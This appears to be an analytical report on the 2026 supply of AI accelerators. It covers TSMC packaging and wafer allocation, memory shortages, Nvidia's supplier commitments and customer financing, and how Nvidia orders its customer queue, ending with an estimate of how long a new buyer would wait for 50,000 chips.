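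New wafer capacity takes even longer. Wei said that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC can add capacity for an existing generation sooner, partly by converting older equipment, but it still has to order the tools well ahead.

### How TSMC divides capacity among chip designers

TSMC decides how many accelerators Nvidia can make before Nvidia divides them among its customers. TSMC's own customers are chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, along with Broadcom and MediaTek, which work with Google on its TPUs. A new owner buying racks has no contract with TSMC and no say in how TSMC divides its capacity.

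Nvidia gets the largest share of CoWoS capacity. In December 2025, DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* reported that Nvidia had booked more than half of the capacity for 2026 and 2027. Its share may be falling. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected AMD to gain share in 2027 at Nvidia's expense. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives forecasts that appear to come from the same analysis, with Nvidia's share falling from 53.4 percent in 2026 to 45.6 percent in 2027 and AMD's rising from 9 to 20 percent.

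Nvidia's packaging supply would still grow by about 60 percent, from about 750,000 wafers in 2026 (53.4 percent of the 1.4 million total) to 1.2 million in 2027. DIGITIMES estimates that Nvidia's demand will grow by a similar amount, 400,000 wafers. It expects Broadcom and MediaTek together to need 393,000 wafers in 2027, about 18 percent of the total demand from TSMC's customers. Google's chip program would then take almost as much packaging as Nvidia's growth.

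The number of accelerators may not grow with the number of wafers. If all of Nvidia's 2026 wafers carried Blackwell at 16 per wafer, they would yield 12 million packages. If all of its 2027 wafers carried Rubin at nine per wafer, they would yield 10.8 million. This is only an illustration, because the real mix will include both generations and some wafers will go to Nvidia's Vera processor. DIGITIMES's figures are consistent with it. DIGITIMES expects 26 million accelerators to ship worldwide in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, or about ten for each wafer its customers need. Each Rubin does more computation than a Blackwell, but a developer that wants a given number of accelerators could find that the number available has not grown.

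Server processors also compete for TSMC's packaging lines. More than half of the growth in AMD's packaging demand comes from its new server processor, Venice, which needs 270,000 wafers, up from 50,000. AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors as well as for accelerators.

TSMC changes this division as orders change. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and Apple still took the largest parts of its advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit had gained more of the wafers that Rubin also needs. Designers that want more than their original allocation may have to pay a premium, which Tom's Hardware reports could raise some costs by as much as 25 percent. Nvidia can probably afford that more easily than most of its rivals, but TSMC would still need to have capacity to sell.

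### Is memory, packaging or wafer supply the limit now?

The manufacturing step that limits production has changed more than once. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and their share fell to an estimated 83 to 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

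As the packaging shortage eased, memory became scarce. The same four companies used 97 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is uncertain because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter, but other evidence supports it. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make for the year. Each accelerator also used much more memory. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025.

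The four companies used only about 10 to 12 percent of advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Phone and computer makers used most of the rest, so a chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding them. It couldn't do that with HBM or CoWoS, because AI companies were already the main customers for both.

By 2026, advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging were all short, and the sources disagree about which shortage mattered most. In January, TSMC's management considered its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three HBM makers effectively sold out. In July, Chen (2026) reported shortages of both advanced wafers and CoWoS in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply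 chain*. The same month, Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that Wei had described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight".

The latest evidence suggests that packaging is the limiting step. Analysts cited by UDN think TSMC's packaging is growing more slowly than its output of processor wafers, which would leave finished dies waiting to be packaged. A Reuters investigation, published by The Standard in November 2026 as *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*, drew on more than a dozen executives and analysts and called packaging a critical bottleneck. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters in October that "we do need more capacity overall". Executives investing in packaging have a reason to stress the shortage, but Su was speaking as a customer. Epoch AI's memory data stop at the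 end of 2025, so HBM could be just as scarce now without appearing in them.

Wafers could become the limit in 2027. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that investors expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent by the end of the year. That same month, analysts cited by UDN expected TSMC's overall shortfall to widen to 15 to 20 percent in 2027, mainly because of demand for server processors. Rubin will add to that pressure because it competes with Apple's chips for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably buys more of those wafers than all four AI chip designers did in 2025.

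Blank silicon wafers are also running short. Formosa Sumco, a Taiwanese wafer maker, reported in November 2026 that its plants were full, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt*. Processors, HBM and interposers all use the same 12-inch wafers, and Formosa Sumco thinks many earlier plans failed to allow for all three growing at once.

A newcomer can't fully avoid the wafer shortage by ordering Blackwell instead. Blackwell uses an older process from TSMC's 5-nanometer family, but TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers. Unless TSMC makes up the lost output elsewhere, the conversion will leave less capacity for older accelerators.

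## How much future supply is already promised when a newcomer orders?

Almost all of the coming year's supply is probably already promised when a newcomer orders. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had agreed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, and its customers still wanted more than its suppliers could make. Nvidia produces 50,000 accelerators in about two days, so a newcomer's wait for a cluster of that size depends mainly on how many orders Nvidia fills first.

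### What Nvidia has promised to buy

A supply commitment is a chipmaker's advance promise to buy wafers, memory, packaging or other inputs. Nvidia's commitments grew from $119 billion at the end of its first fiscal quarter of 2027 to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion on October 25, according to Tom's Hardware. Multiyear agreements to buy memory account for most of the latest increase. A year before the October figure, commitments were $50.3 billion, according to Nvidia financial commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia's results show that quarterly revenue only doubled over that year, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion.

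The $390 billion total would cover more than 13 quarters at the October quarter's rate, when Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent and the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. The total is also 3.4 times that quarter's revenue and three times the roughly $130 billion that Nvidia expects for the next quarter, but those ratios compare what Nvidia pays with what its customers pay.

Nvidia expects to fulfill $69 billion of the commitments by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 (the year after that), $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later. The fiscal 2028 figure is the most relevant to a newcomer's chances. In September, analysts expected Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue to reach $411 billion, according to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia now forecasts growth of about 75 percent for fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue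 to about $720 billion. At the gross margin it expects, 72 to 73 percent, the goods sold would cost Nvidia $194 billion to $201 billion, about the same as the $203 billion in commitments for that year.

That is very close to the $203 billion of commitments. The match is partly coincidence, because some of the money pays for capacity or for parts that Nvidia will sell a year later, and fiscal 2027 revenue will probably exceed the September estimate. Still, Nvidia seems to have arranged nearly all the inputs its forecast requires, and it would need more inputs to sell much more than that.

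### Why the commitments favor Nvidia's customers

MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls* reports that Kress told the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri that the near-term commitments cover items such as wafers, packaging and memory, while the longer agreements help suppliers build capacity for components such as substrates. She told investors that the agreements run to the end of the decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

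A supplier that knows it can sell its output can afford to build a new plant. Nvidia can also give suppliers prepayments or other financial help in return for a claim on output that doesn't exist yet. When a memory maker has already sold next year's HBM to Nvidia, a rival chip designer can't get it by bidding a little more, and the rival's customers have to wait until the rival finds another source.

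Nvidia's rivals also reserve capacity. AMD announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan's chip industry in May 2026, and its chief executive said in October that the company would increase them. Google has reportedly reserved enough capacity at Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. That is about a quarter of the 12.4 million data-center GPUs that Fubon Research, a Taiwanese brokerage's research arm, expects Nvidia to supply that year. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* reports all of these figures.

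Nvidia's commitments secure parts for Nvidia rather than for any particular customer, so a newcomer with an Nvidia order benefits from them only when Nvidia decides to deliver.

### The October 2026 supplier deals

On October 21, at a conference in Berlin, Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light so that chips can exchange data using less power. In November it added a seventh supplier, the substrate maker Kinsus. The table combines Tom's Hardware's account of the October deals with Hardwareluxx's figure for Kinsus.

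| Supplier | Product | Planned expansion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates | Three times the current capacity of its Ono plant in Japan | Not given |
| Unimicron | Substrates | New capacity in Taiwan | From the second quarter of 2027, complete by mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | Upgrades and new plants in South Korea | Nvidia to take a significant share of output by 2028 |
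| Kinsus | Substrates | More than 3.5 times the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia | Not given |
| Amkor | Packaging | Interposer wafer capacity up by more than 300 percent | End of 2028 |
| SPIL | Optical engines | 15 times current capacity | Mid-2027 |
| KYEC | Testing | Nvidia's testing capacity to double from 2026 to 2027 | Singapore from February 2027, United States from April 2027 |

KYEC, a Taiwanese company that already tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, is building a $1.4 billion plant in the United States. Nvidia will pay it $1.1 billion, almost four-fifths of the plant's cost, to reserve testing capacity there.

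These deals won't do much for a newcomer that orders at the end of 2026. Only the testing lines, the optical engines and the first of Unimicron's new capacity should arrive by the middle of 2027, and the Amkor expansion is two years away. The number of accelerators will also grow more slowly than the supply of parts that go into them. Nvidia plans 2.5 times as much dedicated substrate capacity over three years, while Fubon projects that GPU numbers will rise only 51 percent, from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. The different periods may explain some of the gap, but larger packages also use more substrate.

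### Who is already in the queue

Supply commitments measure what Nvidia has promised its suppliers, not its backlog of customer orders. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Hardwareluxx reports a backlog for the October quarter.

A year earlier, in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress described "visibility" of half a trillion dollars in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Visibility is a looser term than backlog, and the total included chips Nvidia had already delivered. The period is also nearly over, so the figure is little help for estimating the queue for 2027.

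Hyperscalers accounted for 56 percent of data-center revenue in the October quarter. Their purchases had grown 71 percent in a year, while sales to everyone else had grown 195 percent, which means the hyperscalers' share was about 69 percent a year earlier. Neoclouds, other companies and governments are taking a growing share of the supply, and a developer buying its first cluster competes with them as well as with Microsoft and Google.

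One direct customer accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Segment Information*. That customer may not be a hyperscaler, because Nvidia's direct customers include contract manufacturers that build servers for others, and one manufacturer could be buying for several cloud companies. Nvidia lists AI model makers among both its direct and indirect customers, so a developer could enter the queue under its own name or a server maker's.

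A few customers buy so much that a small change in their plans can make room for a newcomer. Hyperscalers took about $4.6 billion of Nvidia's data-center products a week in the October quarter. If they all postponed their deliveries by four or five days, Nvidia could fill a $2.8 billion order for 695 GB300 racks without delaying anyone else.

### A $100 billion shortfall

In August 2026, Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling the following year, but that she expected growth of only about 70 percent because supply was limited. Martin inferred that Nvidia could leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. If revenue reaches the analysts' estimate of $411 billion in fiscal 2027, doubling would bring it to $822 billion and 70 percent growth to $699 billion, a gap of $123 billion, which is more than Nvidia sold in the October quarter.

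Nvidia has since raised its forecast to 75 percent. If customers still wanted twice as much, the gap would shrink to about $103 billion. Arcuri asked Kress whether they did. She gave no new number but said demand was still well above the supply behind the 75 percent forecast.

Memory was the largest constraint Nvidia cited in August. Other evidence suggests that CoWoS packaging is the tightest step for the industry overall. Both could be true, because Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity and may therefore be limited more by memory.

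### Working out the wait

The wait for a new order is roughly the number of accelerators Nvidia must deliver first, divided by how fast it delivers them:

wait ≈ backlog ahead of the order ÷ delivery rate

Fubon projects 8.2 million data-center GPUs for 2026, or about 22,500 a day and 158,000 a week. At that rate, 50,000 accelerators equal 2.2 days of supply.

The result is similar for packaging. The order needs 3,100 CoWoS wafers if it is for Blackwells, at about 16 per wafer, or 5,600 if it is for Rubins, at about nine. Nvidia's estimated share of TSMC's packaging for 2026 is 750,000 wafers, or about 2,050 a day, so the order would use 1.5 to 2.7 days of that supply. Dividing Fubon's 8.2 million GPUs by those 750,000 wafers gives 11 per wafer, which is between the two estimates and some evidence that they are about right.

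A newcomer's order of 50,000 accelerators would therefore use very little of Nvidia's capacity. If the queue explained all of the 14 to 26 weeks quoted for a GB300, 2.2 million to 4.1 million accelerators would be ahead of that order. The real queue is shorter because some of the wait is for rack assembly and shipping, but even a quarter of the lower figure would be 11 times the size of the order.

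Nvidia can shorten this wait by moving the order forward. Each customer the newcomer passed would then get its machines about two days later. If Nvidia refused the order, everyone behind it would get theirs about two days sooner. In delivery schedules that run for months, other customers would hardly notice either decision.

Server makers' quotes also suggest that the wait depends on who holds the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the system integrator International Computer Concepts, told Martin that Dell and MSI quoted 12 to 16 weeks for a project when Supermicro could ship in about two. Supermicro had taken the risk of buying stock before it had customers for it, but only for certain models, and no server maker is likely to have 695 spare racks. A director at a large reseller described waits of eight to 12 months for ordinary companies.

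The two-day figure covers all of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, so it is too low for a buyer that insists on the newest generation. At the rate Rubin shipped in its first quarter, the same order could take nearly four weeks of output. Moving that order to the front would delay other Rubin customers by about a month, and they would notice. The delay will shrink as Rubin production grows.

The queue won't move much faster in the next few months. Nvidia's guidance implies that revenue will rise 12 percent in the January quarter, but that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent. Revenue growth also overstates how much faster the queue will move, because Rubin racks cost more than Blackwell racks. Fubon's projections imply that GPU supply will grow about 23 percent a year. A queue that takes 26 weeks to clear at the 2026 rate would take 21 weeks at the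 2027 rate, if no one else joined it.

Ordering late may also cost more. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honor the prices in existing orders, and it plans new prices for fiscal 2028. It hasn't said how much prices will change or for which products.

### Duplicate orders, cancellations and a possible glut

The formula assumes that every order ahead of the newcomer will end in a purchase. In a shortage, though, a buyer can place the same order with Dell and Supermicro, take whichever arrives first and cancel the other. How often this happens now isn't public, but even uncommon duplicate orders could eliminate a shortfall. If customers forecast buying twice this year's sales and Nvidia can supply 1.75 times this year's sales, the shortfall is one-eighth of forecast demand and would disappear if that share never turned into purchases.

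If an eighth of the orders ahead of a newcomer were duplicates, removing them would shorten a 26-week queue only to about 23 weeks.

Cancellations are more likely among buyers that depend on borrowed money. Kress told Arcuri that higher capital costs had led neoclouds to reassess their financial plans, and that Nvidia was being selective about which of their projects it supported. The Observer reported that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations by October 25 but had made no payments on those guarantees. If hyperscalers kept all their orders, the other data-center customers would have to drop about 28 percent of theirs to close the gap, assuming forecast demand splits the way October's sales did.

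Some of the demand also comes from Nvidia itself, which has committed $102 billion to leasing data centers and buying cloud services, up from $74 billion three months earlier. It uses that capacity to design chips and develop its own models. That demand is real, but it could shrink quickly if Nvidia decided to spend less.

Export controls introduced in November removed some buyers, but supply did not visibly loosen. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent the same week, and Kress thought some large cloud companies could redirect capacity they had planned for China-linked customers.

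The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, written while Huang was still chief executive, mentions growing questions in the industry about a possible chip glut the following year. Arcuri asked Kress about concerns that AI spending could peak in 2027 or 2028. She said she had seen no data to support them, and she pointed to more than $2.5 trillion of cloud agreements that hyperscalers and others have yet to fulfill. She also thought power and space for data centers in 2027 were largely in line with plans. As Nvidia's chief financial officer, she has an interest in that view, and the cloud agreements depend on customers being able to pay.

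Rental prices are better evidence because they would probably fall early in a glut, and rents for both the B300 and the old Hopper machines have risen sharply. But the price of tokens, the units in which AI services measure use, has fallen nearly 60 percent since May. Rents can keep rising only if use grows fast enough to make up for the drop. "Nobody knows how long that pricing power is sustained," the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz told the Observer.

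The analysts and resellers Martin consulted said calls to slow down AI development hadn't reduced hardware orders by mid-September. One reseller, whose customers include about 20 neoclouds, had seen no new caution among them. These interviews are weak evidence about 2027 because they took place before OpenAI's later pauses and the November export rules.

If a glut comes, refusing a buyer will cost Nvidia more. It would still owe its suppliers much of the $203 billion it has promised to spend in fiscal 2028, and it might not find another buyer for the racks.

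## How does Nvidia decide which customers are served first?

Nvidia says it fills orders first come, first served, except that a customer whose data center isn't ready can lose its turn. In practice, it has much more discretion. It reportedly asks neoclouds to name their customers before it allocates any chips, and it finances some of the companies waiting in line. Under the stated rule, a newcomer with money and a finished data center would probably get its chips, but outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows the rule because they can't see its order book.

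### The rule in Huang's words

In April 2026, Huang told Patel that Nvidia's allocation process starts long before delivery. He rejected the common view that Nvidia divides scarce chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure they survive.

Nvidia first works with customers to forecast what they will need, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. The customer must then place a purchase order, a formal commitment to buy. Without one, Huang said, "all the talking in the world won't make a difference". Nvidia fills purchase orders first come, first served, unless a customer's data center isn't finished or lacks other parts it needs to run. In those cases, Nvidia may serve another customer first, which Huang described as getting the most out of its own production.

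A customer's forecast probably matters more than Huang made it sound. Nvidia buys parts and starts production based on its own forecasts, which include a customer that shared its plans in early 2026 but not one that first appears in November. If both ordered on the same day, the first would have a much better chance of getting its chips on time.

According to Huang, price doesn't affect a customer's place in line. Nvidia keeps to the price it quotes even if demand soars, because he wants customers to be able to depend on the company. But a seller that won't raise its price in a shortage has more willing buyers than goods, so it needs some other way to choose among them. The fixed price also makes an early place in line valuable. B300 rents have climbed since the chip's introduction, so a neocloud that got its chips early could earn more from them than it had planned.

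In the best-known story of customers lobbying for chips, Musk and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang brought up the story himself, confirming the dinner but denying the begging. He said they only had to place an order and Nvidia would do its best to find the capacity. Even if his version is accurate, Musk and Ellison could talk to Nvidia's chief executive in person, which a newcomer probably couldn't do.

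### What Huang said in 2024 and 2025

Huang's earlier statements were vaguer. On an earnings call in February 2024, he told investors that Nvidia tries "to allocate fairly, and to avoid allocating unnecessarily" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). The second aim suggests that Nvidia was already judging whether customers could use the chips they wanted, which is close to the exception for unready sites that Huang described in 2026.

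He also said that cloud providers, which then made up 40 percent of Nvidia's data-center business, knew the timing and quantities of its future products and their own allocation. A rule that rewards early orders favors customers who learn early what they will be able to order.

According to Robison, Huang needed customers to believe that Nvidia wasn't playing favorites, because customers who suspected favoritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. This gives Nvidia a business reason to be fair, but also a reason to say it is fair even if it isn't.

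In Nvidia's November 2025 results announcement (Nvidia, 2025), Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" but did not say how the company divides them among customers. Only his April 2026 statement describes a queue. Nvidia may have adopted the queue recently, or it may have used one for years without saying so.

### Customer lists and reclaimed chips

The Information reports that Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among its many cloud customers. This suggests that Nvidia doesn't simply serve customers in order, although he might also watch a queue to make sure that his staff follow it.

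Nvidia now reportedly requires neoclouds to submit lists of their customers, and the capacity each customer needs, before it allocates chips, and it can reclaim chips if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. The source is *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), a small outlet's second-hand account of reporting by The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements, so the details are uncertain.

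Huang described to Patel how Nvidia serves another customer first when a site isn't ready. The reported power to reclaim chips goes further, because it would apply after Nvidia had already allocated them. Faisal doesn't explain whether it covers chips that a neocloud has paid for or received. The most likely case is chips that Nvidia has set aside but not shipped because a late data center has nowhere to install them, so machines already running don't seem to be at risk.

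The customer lists are harder to fit into a first-come, first-served rule, because the names of a neocloud's customers don't show when it placed its order or whether its building is finished. Nvidia could still use the lists to avoid overcounting demand. If a developer looking for capacity approached three neoclouds, each might order enough chips to serve it, and Nvidia could see from the three lists that the orders were for the same customer. The lists would also help Nvidia enforce limits on renting to Chinese companies. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that Nvidia's sellers have recently tightened these limits.

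Whatever the reason for the lists, Nvidia would also learn from them which developers are behind a neocloud's order. A developer that Nvidia refused to supply would then find it harder to rent the same chips.

Much of this may depend on Huang personally. He resigned on November 12, 2026, over a personal relationship that raised national security concerns, and the board reinstated him on November 23. On the day he resigned, CoreWeave's shares fell about 9 percent and Nebius's 16 percent, although Nebius had also issued a weak forecast that day (Gioino, 2026, *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was*). When he returned, CoreWeave rose 22 percent and Nebius 20 percent (Asianet Newsable, *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*).

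These price moves suggest that investors think Huang matters to the neoclouds, but they are weak evidence of how Nvidia allocates chips. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Nvidia's own shares rose more than 31 percent on his return, so the neoclouds' shares may have just followed the market.

Nvidia's board also created a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls, and the company is recruiting a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. Both have a role in deciding whether Nvidia can legally ship to a customer, but neither has an announced role in choosing which lawful customers are served first.

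### How Nvidia finances its customers

Most neoclouds borrow heavily to buy accelerators and repay the debt from rental income, so lenders worry that the machines will sit unrented. In July 2026, Nvidia began offering to rent back unused capacity from neocloud partners at a fixed rate, which gives lenders a minimum income to count on. Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that this kind of backing lowers the lender's risk and therefore the interest rate. CoreWeave had $35 billion of debt at the end of June, and each percentage point of interest on that amount costs $350 million a year.

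Nvidia supports its customers in several other ways. The table lists some of the largest known amounts, from Asianet Newsable, Gioino and Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

| Form of support | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in CoreWeave | $2 billion | Asianet Newsable |
| Announced investment in Nebius | $2 billion | Asianet Newsable |
| Option to buy shares in IREN, another neocloud | Up to $2.1 billion | Asianet Newsable |
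| Agreement to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell | $6.3 billion | Asianet Newsable |
| Conditional agreements with neoclouds | $32 billion | Observer |
| Guarantees of other companies' obligations | Up to $118 billion | Observer |
| Possible backing for a $500 billion financing platform | Up to $125 billion | Gioino |

The amounts shouldn't be added together, because they may overlap and most are upper limits. The financing platform was still subject to final agreements in August, according to Verdict. Nvidia's partners in it are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR.

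Nvidia's total financial support for customers is hard to measure for the same reason. An analysis by The Information, cited in Dina's *Huang* (2026), put its support for neoclouds and other large customers at more than $170 billion as of July. Up to $164.5 billion of that was guarantees and other commitments, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default, and the rest was more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI cloud companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for companies that widen its market beyond the technology giants.

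Nvidia also gives customers more time to pay. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). Nvidia was selling about $1 billion of products a day, so the extra 15 days gave customers roughly $16 billion more in short-term credit. Tunguz thinks this helped fund buyers outside the hyperscalers.

The $32 billion of conditional agreements probably give Nvidia its most direct influence over neoclouds. The Observer mentions two conditions, financing and working equipment, and Faisal lists a third, Nvidia's approval. If Faisal is right, Nvidia could refuse to support a neocloud that had met every other condition. But the approval could just be a routine check that the equipment works.

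Kress has promised to be selective about which neoclouds Nvidia supports. The Australian neocloud Firmus sought as much as $5.5 billion in a stock market listing but withdrew it in October because global investors weren't interested enough. Nvidia, already a shareholder, was then in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more, according to Dina. Without that kind of help, a neocloud may be unable to place a purchase order. The first-come, first-served rule applies only to orders that customers can afford to place, so Nvidia's investments help determine which customers it covers.

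Huang told Patel that Nvidia lost Anthropic as a customer because it wasn't in a position to invest the billions of dollars Anthropic needed in its early years. Google and Amazon did invest, and Anthropic used their computing power in return. Huang said he wouldn't make the same mistake again. Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic, reportedly up to $10 billion, and up to $30 billion in OpenAI.

### The dispute over approved customers

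In July 2026, Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, a program in which it commits to rent capacity in newly built data centers and guarantees them a minimum revenue. In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud providers in the program that they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had put some of the deals on hold, partly because its attempts to influence partners' operations had irritated them and partly because of internal concerns about antitrust scrutiny.

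Nvidia denied pausing the program. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*) that it "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The Journal had reported a hold on some deals, not the end of the program, so both accounts could be true. The statement doesn't address whether Nvidia had to approve the cloud providers' customers.

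Nvidia had some reason to want a say in who the tenants were, because a company that promises to pay for unrented capacity can lose a lot of money if tenants are unreliable. But it could protect itself by setting a minimum credit standard for all tenants. Approving each one individually would let Nvidia deny rented machines to a developer that could easily pay, even if the cloud provider wanted to keep that developer as a customer.

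The claim covers only neoclouds that took Nvidia's money under this program. The customer lists reported in November apply more widely, to neoclouds that want Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia could ask for a list without claiming a right to veto the names on it. There is no good evidence that Nvidia must approve every company that rents one of its accelerators.

Nvidia's commitments may also have shrunk. Tom's Hardware put them at $36 billion in August, and the conditional agreements stood at $32 billion on October 25. If both figures measure the same thing, the total fell by $4 billion, which would fit Kress's remarks about being selective.

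### How much room does the rule leave for favorites?

A queue is neutral only if everyone agrees on when each customer joined it. Huang told Patel that the purchase order determines a customer's place, but he didn't explain what happens when a customer enlarges an order, changes to a newer product or orders through a server maker. A company that changed an old Blackwell order to a Rubin order might keep its original place or go to the back, which could change a large customer's wait by months.

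Readiness leaves more room for judgment. A hyperscaler with dozens of sites can send racks to another building when one is late. A new owner usually has only one building, so any delay there makes it unready. Even if Nvidia treated both companies identically, the newcomer would lose its turn more often.

Established neoclouds also run late. Nebius delayed deliveries to Microsoft at a New Jersey site while it switched from temporary to permanent power. IREN moved a target from the end of 2026 to January, with a possible delay to late February, because of a design change and supplier timing. Asianet Newsable doesn't report that Nvidia took chips from either company, though neither would want to publicize it. If Nvidia tolerates delays at neoclouds in which it has a financial interest but takes chips back from others, its exception for unready sites is a form of favoritism.

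The first deliveries of Vera Rubin racks also don't show clearly whether Nvidia favors companies it has backed. In August, Verdict reported racks operating at partners that included Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Nvidia has backed two of these, the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, with billions of dollars. But both also have experience running Nvidia's hardware at scale, so they may have received early racks because they were ready. Nvidia's money probably helped them get ready, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

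Nvidia also has good reasons to follow its own rule most of the time. Idle chips in an unfinished building don't help anyone, and a reputation for favoritism would encourage its largest customers to move to their own chip designs. But a customer who loses its place has no published standard to appeal to. Huang has described a similar arrangement with TSMC, Nvidia's most important supplier. He told Patel that the companies have no legal contract and that there is always "some rough justice". That can work well between companies that have done business for almost 30 years, but a first-time buyer has no such history to rely on.

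### Does Nvidia spread supply to avoid depending on hyperscalers?

Nvidia has a clear motive to favor neoclouds. In April, Patel put the five largest hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue at 60 percent, and several of them design their own accelerators. Neoclouds generally don't, so they are less likely to become competitors. Fortune (2026) noted in August that Nvidia no longer depends only on the budgets of four or five large technology companies.

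The sales figures partly support this theory. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center sales has fallen over the past year. In the July quarter of 2026, sales to hyperscalers grew 13 percent from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25 percent, according to Tunguz. But in the October quarter, hyperscalers' purchases grew 23 percent and everyone else's grew 18 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia would be unlikely to let that happen in a shortage if it were determined to steer chips away from hyperscalers.

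Demand from other customers has also grown, so they could have gained a larger share of Nvidia's output without special treatment in the queue. According to Fortune, Kress said that venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70 percent of this money goes to computing. That implies around $280 billion of spending on computing, some of it with neoclouds.

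Huang also argued against the theory by telling Patel that hyperscalers use most of the Nvidia hardware they buy to serve cloud customers rather than for their own AI projects. If so, Nvidia's sales reach thousands of companies, and dividing customers into hyperscalers and everyone else exaggerates its dependence on a few buyers. But the hyperscalers still decide how many chips to order, and they could eventually offer those cloud customers chips they designed themselves instead.

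Speaking about investments in companies that build AI models, Huang also told Patel that Nvidia doesn't pick winners, and that when he invests in one, he invests in all of them. He explained that Nvidia was once one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, and its first design was so wrong that anyone picking winners would have expected it to fail.

That argument doesn't extend easily to neoclouds. When Patel asked why Nvidia supports them, Huang said that they come to Nvidia for help and that they need a business plan, expertise and passion. Nvidia has to judge whether each applicant has these, so it is choosing among them even if it doesn't try to predict which will succeed. Kress has also promised to be selective, which is hard to reconcile with supporting everyone.

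Nvidia is clearly spending a lot of money to broaden its customer base. The evidence that it also moves neoclouds ahead of hyperscalers in the queue is much weaker.

### An unknown buyer with an order for 50,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer that Nvidia has never dealt with has the cash for 695 GB300 racks and orders them from a server maker on December 1, 2026. At the quoted lead times, its first racks should arrive between March 9 and June 1, 2027.

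The developer's place in Nvidia's queue depends on the server maker. If the server maker already has unassigned GB300s on order, the developer could get chips from an order placed months earlier. Otherwise, the server maker must place a new order at the back of the queue. Huang's rule covers only how Nvidia treats its own customers, and the server maker can divide its supply and set its prices however it likes. The developer can't pay Nvidia to move up the queue, but it may be able to pay the server maker for machines intended for someone else.

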